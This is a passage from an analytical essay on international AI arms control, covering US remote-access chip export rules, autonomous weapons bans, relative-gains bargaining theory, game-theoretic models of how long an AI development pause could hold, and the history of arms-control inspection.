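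A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) calculates that the threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, fewer than the thousands that companies use to train frontier models. China is the main target, but Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border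 Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries whose companies the rule covers, including Russia.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as closing a loophole that lets companies use data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The agency wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate business, but not in ways that threaten American security. If it is dangerous for a Chinese company to own a chip, letting that company rent the same chip in Malaysia makes little sense.

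Beijing complains that the United States is using security as a pretext and extending its rules beyond its borders. China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and it threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", its term for one country applying its laws inside others, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

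The complaint about reach has some basis. The same American agency used to advise that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026), but it now holds that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Few companies in the business can have been completely surprised by the new rule, though, since the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to stop the practice.

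These controls would distort any treaty on compute. In the earlier example, a common ceiling of 50 units let the follower grow from 15 to 50. But if the leader refuses to sell it chips and it cannot make enough of its own, the follower stays near 15 and gains little from the higher limit. American negotiators would say that the United States had cut its compute in half while China had given up nothing. Chinese negotiators would reply that their country had already been held back for years by a rule it never agreed to, and would want the controls lifted as part of the deal. Lifting them would let China close the gap, which is what the controls exist to prevent. In 1922 Britain and the United States compensated Japan for its smaller fleet with a promise about bases. The United States could offer chip exports in a similar way, but they are worth far more to it than the bases were.

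### Who would miss autonomous weapons most?

Lamberth and Scharre find that states resist limits on weapons of high military value, even when those weapons do great harm. They count a weapon as having high military value if it is effective, reaches targets nothing else can, or gives a decisive advantage in battle. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but most of the world has given up chemical weapons while global nuclear disarmament remains out of reach. They attribute this to the difference in military value. That value also varies from army to army, as the case of autonomous weapons shows.

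The pilot of an attack drone needs a radio link to see through its camera and steer it. If a jammer near the target breaks the link, the drone usually crashes or misses. Software that can find a target and finish the attack on its own makes jamming much less useful. It also reduces the number of soldiers needed, because one soldier can launch several drones instead of flying each one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that jamming stops 60 of every 100 piloted drones but only 20 of every 100 autonomous ones. If a ban on autonomous weapons made armies switch to piloted drones, successful attacks would fall from 80 to 40 per 100 drones. An army that made 70% of its successful strikes with autonomous drones would lose 35% of its total, while the same ban would take only 5% from an army that had plenty of artillery and aircraft and made 10% of its successful strikes that way.

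Ukraine is close to the first case. It has less than a third of Russia's population, and in 2024 it lowered the minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25 to find more soldiers. Both armies have heavily jammed the radio links to each other's drones since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, but Russia has more men, artillery and aircraft to fall back on.

A ban might hurt Ukraine less than this suggests. Both sides have flown drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, although the cable limits their range. Much would also depend on how the ban defined an autonomous weapon. Many definitions would exclude a drone that homes in on a target its pilot has already chosen, because a person made the choice. Ding believes people have exaggerated how much drones now rely on AI in battle. If so, Ukraine would mostly be giving up capabilities it hopes to have soon,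 which a government at war may value as highly as those it already has.

A ban on autonomous weapons could weaken the United States in a war over Taiwan, despite its large conventional forces. American forces would be far from home, and China could bring more ships and missiles. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, mainly to offset those numbers. China has the larger forces near Taiwan and a huge drone industry, and would rely less on autonomy to make up for a lack of people. Its armed forces still want it, and Anthropic reports that they are already using DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

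### Would only some states keep the rule?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), one of whom is at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, argue that an AI treaty would in practice bind the United States but not China. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, they reason that American companies would more or less obey a treaty because American law stands behind it. In China the Communist Party stands above the law, and they expect it to make sure that Chinese companies don't obey. They cite Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on nuclear agreements. They add that a general slowdown would benefit China because it is behind in both models and chips. They want the United States to deny chips to China and its allies and to develop AI as fast as it can.

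The historical evidence for their argument is stronger than either of those. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world, after the United States had ended its own. Morrow's study of wartime violations, which Lamberth and Scharre cite, also gives the argument some support. Morrow found that democratic institutions make states somewhat more likely to keep obeying a treaty after an enemy has broken it, though such restraint is still rare.

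American promises look less reliable from Beijing. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. It has left the Paris climate agreement twice. Leaving with notice is legal and isn't cheating, and the 2019 withdrawal followed a Russian violation. The 2018 withdrawal from the nuclear deal with Iran is harder to defend, because Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and international inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping the terms. A state that gave up compute or weapons under an AI agreement could likewise see its partner leave after the next election.

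The US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaty obligations have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A treaty limit on AI training might therefore bind companies in California only after Congress passed such a law, and a later Congress could repeal that law.

The United States has also broken treaties in secret. After 2001 the CIA tortured prisoners at hidden sites abroad, although the country had ratified the Convention against Torture. The press and the courts did not prevent this, but they exposed and limited some of what the government was doing. The Washington Post revealed the prisons in November 2005 with the help of officials who talked, and the following June the Supreme Court ruled that the government's planned military trials at Guantánamo violated the Geneva Conventions. An engineer who learned of an illegal training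 run at an American company could go to reporters and to judges who might listen, while an engineer in China would have neither and could expect prison for speaking out.

Dodge and Hochberg are right that, without inspections, a secret breach is more likely to come to light in the United States than in China, and an American president would have to take that into account. This difference is a reason to ask for strong checks and for limits on things that a rival can see from outside. It does not show that China would break any rule it signed, since that would also depend on what China stood to gain. For example, if a ceiling on compute were higher than China could reach with the chips it has, China would have no reason to break it, while American companies would be tempted to.

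The press can also expose a breach too late. The secret prisons operated for more than three years before the Post reported on them. If the American lead is about seven months, a breach hidden for three years could change which country was ahead several times.

### Three rules, five states

The table applies these differences to three possible rules: a ban on autonomous weapons, a ceiling on the compute used to train any one model, and a ban on releasing powerful models openly. The ratings are rough judgements, and each rule's exact terms could change most of them.

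| State | Ban on autonomous weapons | Ceiling on training compute | Ban on open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Medium: strong forces, but wants autonomy to offset Chinese numbers | High: its companies would reach the ceiling first | Low: its leading labs mostly sell closed models |
| China | Medium: ample people and factories, but active work on swarms | Low if the ceiling is above its reach, high if it fixes the gap | High: open models win its companies users abroad |
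| Russia | Medium: jammed links, but more soldiers than Ukraine | Low: no frontier lab, and chip controls already apply | Medium to high: depends on foreign models it can run at home |
| Ukraine | High: short of soldiers and facing heavy jamming | Low: no frontier lab | Medium: loses models it can adapt, but has friendlier suppliers |
| A state at peace with no frontier lab | Low if its conventional forces are ample | Low at first, higher if it hopes to build a lab | High: loses its cheapest independent source of AI |

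Every rule in the table would burden at least one state. The ceiling would barely constrain three of the five states today, which would make it easy to pass in a United Nations vote but wouldn't make the United States more likely to accept it. The burden on the United States would also depend on what the ceiling counted. Qian cites an estimate that pre-training, the first and once the largest stage of building a model, used 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and is projected to use 7% by late 2026. A ceiling on that stage alone would leave most of their compute unrestricted.

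A state with no lab could become a problem for the others if it stayed outside the treaty. Finke considers a non-member that acquires enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit. Members would want to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, so Finke recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice. That notice period would protect the United States against an outsider, but it would also give China only four months' warning if the United States decided to leave.

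The losses from a ban on open release would grow over time. People would keep the models they had already downloaded, so on the first day a state without a lab would still have models about four months behind the frontier. After two years, if the frontier kept moving and nobody broke the ban, its newest open model would be more than two years behind. It could pay for closed models instead, but then a foreign government could cut off its access. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from public release, as Dodge and Hochberg recount in the journal version of their article. China might lose less from the ban than the table suggests because, according to Anthropic, Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models closed. If they continue, the states that lose most from the ban would be those that had no part in building the models.

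## Why would a state refuse a rule that makes both sides safer?

One reason rivals refuse rules that would benefit both is that each compares its own gain with the other's. The political scientist Joseph Grieco made this argument in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). No authority protects states from one another, so a state's safety depends on its strength relative to others, and a partner that gains more from a deal may become a more dangerous enemy. A state's relative gains are what it gains from an agreement compared with what its rival gains. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes Grieco's conclusion that a state worried about relative gains "will eschew cooperation" even if it would bring "large absolute gains".

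### A gain of 6 against a gain of 10

Suppose a rule on AI would be worth 10 to state A and 6 to state B, in invented units of security. If each looked only at its own gain, both would sign. But suppose each subtracts w times the other's gain, where w measures how much a rival's gain worries it. A then values the rule at 10 − 6w, and B values it at 6 − 10w. Once w exceeds 0.6, B's value is negative, so B refuses a rule that would make it safer. A still wants the rule until w passes about 1.67.

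A can save the deal by giving B 2 units. Each then gains 8 and values the rule at 8 − 8w, which is positive for any w below 1.

Grieco's own formula takes a state's gain and subtracts k times the gap between the two gains. B then values the original rule at 6 − 4k and refuses it once k exceeds 1.5. This is the same refusal point as before, because w corresponds to k/(1 + k). The formula also shows why an equal split works so well, since it leaves no gap for k to multiply.

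An equal split is only one of the transfers that would work. If w is 0.8, anything from about 1.1 to 2.9 units satisfies both states, but A would rather give 1.1 and B would rather receive 2.9. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that nearly all attempts at cooperation begin with a contest like this, which the states must settle before they can enforce anything. The longer they expect an agreement to last, the easier it is to enforce, because a state that cheats has more future cooperation to lose. But a longer agreement also gives each state more reason to hold out for better terms.

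Fearon's main example is the early Cold War. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles knew the arms race was costly, but he expected the Soviet Union to give way first. An American official who expects chip controls to widen the lead over China could use the same argument to delay a treaty on AI.

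A state that expects to fall further behind without a rule has an incentive to accept one. Lieshout's main objection to Grieco is that Grieco neglects what would happen without a deal. A state will accept an ally's larger gain if the alliance saves it from destruction. In the example, suppose that without the rule A would race ahead and gain 4, while B would lose 4. B then compares 6 − 10w with the rule to −4 − 4w without it, and prefers the rule as long as w is below about 1.67. Japan in 1922 also faced a costly arms race if it did not accept a smaller fleet.

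The size of w also depends on what the agreement covers. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributes states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to their preferences, as most earlier work had. A government could therefore care a lot about a rival's gain from one agreement and little about the rival's gain from another. Fearon thinks Grieco counted too many ordinary economic worries as evidence for his theory. He argues that a partner's faster growth should count only if leaders fear that the partner will use it to threaten or extort. By that test, w should be close to zero for a rule on labelling AI-generated images and high for a cap on training models that can break into a rival's networks.

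*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) argues that worries about relative gains also tend to weaken as the number of states grows. Suppose B has nine rivals and compares its own gain with their average. If the rule gives 10 to A and 6 to each of the other eight, the average is about 6.4, and B accepts the rule until w reaches 0.93. If A were its only rival, B would accept the rule only until w reached 0.6. This is an argument for negotiating AI rules among many states at once.

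Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System*, replies that these worries can persist in a larger group if states compare percentage gains, and if the number of states has grown because some broke up. Snidal himself accepts that relative gains may still affect cooperation when a few states matter most. This is true of frontier AI, where China would still worry about the United States gaining more than it did, even if other countries gained less.

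### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

A state may also refuse because it expects the other side to cheat. How serious this problem is depends on what a state would gain by cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it thinks the other probably will.

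*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, is a trust dilemma. In the paper's example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 1 + p, so a state should hold back whenever p is more than one in nine. The paper concludes that checks on such an agreement could be far from perfect and still work.

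Their case depends on a state gaining very little by racing alone. They start by assuming, as people who want to race usually do, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a nuclear-armed rival that saw the project coming would fear for its deterrent and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if its makers lost control, and a race leaves less time to learn how to keep control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to carry out a coup at home.

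This is a good reply to someone who accepts the assumption. It is weaker against a government that expects AI to strengthen its armed forces gradually, because such a government has less reason to fear a pre-emptive attack or a system that could overpower its makers. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed and make their case only for superintelligence.

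A trust dilemma can still end in a race. In another of their examples, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and regards that outcome as equally bad. The United States therefore builds one. A mistaken estimate of the other side's plans would be enough to cause this, even if neither side is greedy.

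Concern for relative gains can also turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. If we again subtract w times the rival's payoff, this time using Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 − 10w, while racing alone is still worth 2 because the rival gets nothing. Racing alone becomes the better choice only when w exceeds 0.8, which is very high. This fits Snidal's more general finding that, between two states, concern for relative gains makes the prisoner's dilemma a better description of world politics, but matters much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to start with.

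### When breaking a promise changes the balance

States that deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate through reciprocity even in a prisoner's dilemma, as the superpowers did over anti-satellite weapons. Fearon describes the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests as self-enforcing in the same way. Each side could easily detect a test by the other and resume its own testing, and neither would have lost much by testing second.

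Retaliation fails if the first breach leaves the victim too weak to carry it out. Fearon's example is civil war. Two factions may both prefer sharing power to fighting on, but whichever of them gains control of the state can then crush the other. Neither can rely on the other's promise not to do so, even a sincere one, because nobody can hold a faction to its promise once it is in power. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

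AI could create the same problem between states. A state that broke a pause might become able to disable its rival's networks, or gain a lead that grows because better models help to build the next ones. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its software by May, though humans still chose the goals. If AI came to do most of the research as well, a rival that learned of the breach six months late might not be able to catch up.

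Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war, including when states bargain over something that affects their future bargaining power. The transfer of 2 units from A to B in the earlier example could affect that power. Cash would add little to B's military strength quickly, but advanced chips would give B some of the means to break the agreement.

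Secrecy makes the problem worse. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarises work by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro, who argue that a military build-up everyone can see does not lead to war. The rival can threaten to act before the build-up pays off, which deters the state from starting one. The danger comes from build-ups that a state can hide or pass off as something else. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this to AI. Satellites can help estimate how much computing power a rival has, but they can't show what the rival is running or how good its unreleased models are.

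Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion about a pause. It believes companies could hide training runs far more easily than states can hide missile silos, and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continues while others stop could take the lead. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic, since a superintelligence project would need huge new data centres that satellites can easily see. But watching for new data centres would not catch a state that used its existing ones for a forbidden training run.

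Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. It argues that a pause by one company would achieve much less and mainly change who was in front. Anthropic competes for that lead itself, so its account of the temptation to keep going is probably well informed.

### How long could a pause hold?

Economists and political scientists have built formal models of technology races. Emery-Xu and co-authors (2024) studied how competing countries' safety choices depend on what each knows about the other's capabilities and on how decisive winning would be. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long a pause between two rivals could last. The aim was to test proposals such as Plan A, in which the United States and China would stop frontier development for five years.

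His model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, and each can pause or advance. Survival adds 1 to a country's payoff. Strategic control over what follows is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out, meaning it breaks the agreement to get ahead before the other can respond. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do.

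| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout: this country advances alone | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race: both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: only the other country advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by advancing, whatever its rival does: 3.2 rather than 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if the rival advances. Without any checks, both advance and get 1.0 each, although a mutual pause would have given them 2.5 each.

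Gan disagrees with Katzke and Futerman about which dilemma this is, and the answer depends on how dangerous it is to advance alone. In Gan's game, advancing alone has a 20% chance of causing catastrophe. If that chance were above 34%, advancing alone would be worse for a state than cooperating, and the game would become a trust dilemma. Governments with different private estimates of this risk could sign the same treaty with very different intentions.

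Monitoring can make the pause hold despite the temptation to cheat. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time. If the rival does find out and restarts its own programme, both are back in a race and the cheat gets 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the rival does better by racing than by waiting. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

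The monitoring needed for a 32% chance of discovering a secret programme depends on the response window, which is the time a state has to act on a rival's breakout before its position is lost. At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months. In the model, inspectors discover a secret programme at random, at an average monthly rate, and monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times that rate. A 32% chance of discovery within 12 months requires a rate of 0.032 a month, or one discovery every 31 months on average, which lowers each country's payoff by 0.86. Neither would accept a loss of more than 1.5, which is what it gains by pausing instead of racing.

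An agreement is possible only if the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating costs each country no more than it gains from cooperation. A shorter window needs faster, more expensive monitoring. With Gan's numbers, the cost reaches 1.5 when the window shrinks to 6.89 months.

The follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap because it learns much of what it knows from the leader. In Gan's model, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from this learning, which he calls diffusion. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it and must cover the last part of the gap with its own slower research. Gan derives the 81% from his assumptions about the lag and the catch-up time, and nobody has measured it. The American accusations of distillation, if true, would make a high figure more plausible.

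During the pause, both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so after two years each country has 16 times as much as when the pause began. Returns diminish in Gan's model, so 16 times the compute makes research only four times as fast. Even so, a follower that cheats in the second year can catch up much sooner than one that cheats on the first day. The response window falls to 5.74 months after two years, even though neither side has broken the agreement and the gap between their AI models has not changed.

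| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff left to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 each country would rather race than keep paying the inspectors. Cooperation holds until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, it holds until month 31.8. By then, the time left in the planned 36-month pause is less than a cheating country would need to catch up, and the simple game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start.

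Cooperation ends at month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its programme, or if compute doubles every three months instead of every six. It lasts until month 25.5 if both countries also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and each can check that the other does, because the pause becomes safer and therefore worth more to both.

### The leader's fear and the follower's fear

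A leader in Gan's pause has good reason to fear that the follower will catch up. Its lead looks as large after two years as it did on the first day, but it has less than half the time to respond to a breakout. The monitoring in the model only makes cheating not worth the risk, and a follower that cheated at the start would still succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries spent their whole gain of 1.5 on monitoring, a breakout on the first day would succeed about half the time. A defence ministry might well reject a treaty with those odds, even if the incentives discouraged cheating.

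The follower fears that the pause will keep it in second place. Gan's main example doesn't show this because it gives each country half of the control if they race. A leader with a head start would probably win more. If the leader's share were 60%, the pause would be worth 2.86 to the leader and 2.14 to the follower. A successful breakout would still be worth 3.2 to either country, so the follower would be more tempted to cheat, and cooperation would end after only 2.9 months.

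The problem of relative gains also returns in the 60% case. Compared with a race, and after paying for enough monitoring on the first day, the follower would gain 0.10 from the pause and the leader 0.34. If the follower subtracted w times the leader's gain from its own, it would refuse the pause once w exceeded about 0.29.

The leader could sell the follower chips to make up the difference, but this would leave the leader less time to respond. A follower with as much compute as the leader but still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's original monitoring cost, no agreement could start between such closely matched rivals, though at half that cost one could.

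If the two countries were equal in capability as well, a country that cheated would pull ahead at once with any secret progress. A pause could then work only if a small lead were harmless. Gan finds that cooperation would hold until month 12.4 if a country needed a lead equal to 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, but could not begin if a six-month lead were enough.

The gap that the follower resents therefore also gives the leader time to detect cheating and respond. If China caught up, it would no longer have reason to complain about second place, but each side would have less warning of a breakout by the other, so a treaty might not become easier.

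The follower also has to worry that the leader will cheat. Gan assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond, however long the pause had lasted. If that window also shrank as compute grew, cooperation would end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. The American government could not fully answer this worry by pointing to its own openness, because the leader has more compute and could use it to move faster.

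### How much weight can the model bear?

Gan's inputs are illustrative. He chose the monitoring cost and the game's catastrophe risks himself, and he writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. His dates illustrate how the parts of the problem fit together and don't forecast how long a real treaty would last. He also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and he treats each review of the pause as a one-off game. Repeated reviews might make cooperation easier, because a country that cheated would lose the benefits of later rounds.

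The model also assumes that the leader's position is lost once the follower passes its frozen frontier, and this assumption matters more for the leader. But in Gan's simulation, even when the follower cheats from the first day and overtakes a leader that waits out all 36 months, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It does so in month 39.6, because it restarts with far greater research capacity. The follower's breakout is therefore dangerous only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because it allows a successful cyberattack. If it isn't, the leader has less to fear from a pause than the 18.9-month figure implies.

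The level of danger also affects whether cooperation is possible. The risks in the game are much milder than those in the simulation behind it, where a full-speed race by both countries ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At that risk, the leader would rather let the other country cheat than start a race, so its threat to restart is not believable and monitoring cannot deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. At the original monitoring cost, cooperation is then possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the danger is much lower, with a 28% chance of catastrophe in a race, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth less and cooperation ends almost immediately.

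The simulation also shows why the two countries would want a joint pause. If the leader paused alone for a year, the risk would fall from 80% to 29%, and if both paused for a year, it would fall only slightly further, to 27%. But the leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken, while a joint pause can continue, and after two years the risk is 7%. This assumes that the first country to finish makes both safe. If the follower's programme instead continues to completion, the risk after a two-year joint pause is 79%, because the follower does less safety research.

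Gan counts only the money and staff that monitoring requires. He leaves out the harm from what inspectors might learn about a country's secrets, which is the most important omission for rival states. In his main example, the agreement can start only if the total burden of monitoring is less than about 1.74 times his original figure. So if exposing secrets did three-quarters as much harm as inspection cost in money and staff, both countries would refuse the agreement on the first day.

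## Why does inspection not remove the disadvantage?

Gan counts inspectors' budgets but leaves out the harm from what inspectors might learn. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this harm is the main obstacle to arms control. They think inspectors' budgets are usually trivial next to the cost of an arms race.

### Too little access or too much

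In their model, one state inspects another that might secretly arm. The inspecting state needs a good enough chance of catching a breach to deter cheating. The inspected state needs to be sure that inspections won't expose so many weaknesses that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. More access makes cheating riskier but also exposes more weaknesses. If deterring cheating takes more access than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

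Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, Coe and Vaynman's condition for deterring a cheat is:

(λ + t(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, G is the value of success, and k is the cost of trying. S is the most a cheat can lose if the deal collapses, and t is the chance that inspectors notice an unfinished programme. The expression in brackets is the chance that the breach comes to light, either because the weapon works and everyone can see it or because inspectors find the programme first.

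Suppose, for illustration, that G is 100, S is 20 and k is 2. If a secret programme has a 10% chance of success per period, inspectors need a 33% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, they need 87.5%. If the inspected state can safely allow only enough access for a 60% chance of detection, the two states could limit the weapon that is slower to develop but not the faster one.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however fast a state could arm. Inspectors could watch everything, so the other side would learn of a breach at once and be no worse off than without a deal. This assumes that keeping the deal does not slow the other side's response. If a rival broke the deal, a leading state that had paused its AI programme and needed two months to restart it would be worse off than if it had never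 signed.

Iraq shows that the trade-off can make inspection fail even when a state has no active weapons programmes to hide. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which concealed weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off. Their conclusion assumes that the United States would have accepted disarmament and left Saddam in power.

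Between the world wars, Britain wanted to hide a different secret, its own weakness. The naval treaties needed no inspectors, because battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies could count them. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain opposed inspection. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level" that was acceptable only while other countries did not know about it. British ministers feared that France, which relied on a British guarantee against German attack, would find out how little the guarantee was worth.

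In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union got around this problem by limiting what inspectors could learn. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but decided they could not accept such inspections themselves because Soviet visitors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. They then proposed intrusive inspection of a single production plant, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could have hidden some violations under this arrangement, but both sides judged that the inspections would reveal enough.

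### Silos, fermenters and data centres

Whether such a compromise exists depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how easily an observer can tell the military version of 24 technologies from the civilian one, and how widely each technology is used for other purposes. If the two versions look alike, inspectors need more access. If the technology is used throughout the armed forces and the economy, each visit exposes more information unrelated to the treaty.

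| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: satellites could check the first limits | Warships: intelligence services could check the limits |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel plants: states accept intrusive inspections | Biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons: almost no limits, and none with working checks |

Missile limits were once harder to verify. When the superpowers discussed a freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flight. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. Over the next few years, the Soviet armed forces moved their missiles into underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and kept flying from well-known sites. By the time of SALT I, the Americans no longer needed to ask for inspections. Coe and Vaynman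 credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the growing difference between missiles and space rockets.

Biotechnology has both problems. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. The factory around it may also hold commercial secrets unconnected with weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". A technology can also enter the dead zone as it develops. Early satellites did few jobs, and American intelligence could tell Soviet scientific satellites from weapons. From the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and commerce and armies both came to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed.

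Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, places large-scale AI training somewhere between silos and fermenters. A cluster of thousands of chips is a large industrial installation that uses a conspicuous amount of electricity. But the same cluster can serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency on the same day.

Battlefield software is harder to inspect than either. There may be no special building to find, and an update can change what a drone does without changing its hardware. Inspecting the code closely enough to confirm compliance could show an enemy how to defeat it. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Researchers who study what happens inside neural networks cannot yet offer evidence that their whole field would accept as conclusive.

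Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail, and suggest rules about behaviour instead, because other states can observe what an army does. But those states would observe a violation only after the damage was done. The prediction also goes beyond the study's evidence, because the 24 technologies it covers do not include AI. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve other weapons. They also assumed that inspectors would examine algorithms, whereas inspectors checking a limit on training compute might only need to examine the computers.

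### Three inspections a year, or seven

Two governments that agree on what to inspect still have to decide how much inspection is enough. In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to some of the suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would allow two or three visits a year and often said that more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

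TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that the number of inspections the United States asked for fell from 20 in 1960 to seven by February 1963. In between, President Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) explained that the United States had come down from between 12 and 20 to between eight and ten. Khrushchev thought that an American negotiator had already offered two to four, in conversations held without an interpreter.

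Officials in Washington did not agree on the number of inspections either. On 6 February, American policy was still ten. That day William Foster, head of the government's arms control agency, told the director of the CIA that six would be acceptable, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Twelve days later, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Kennedy that "6 or 8 to 10" would do, according to notes printed as the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963).

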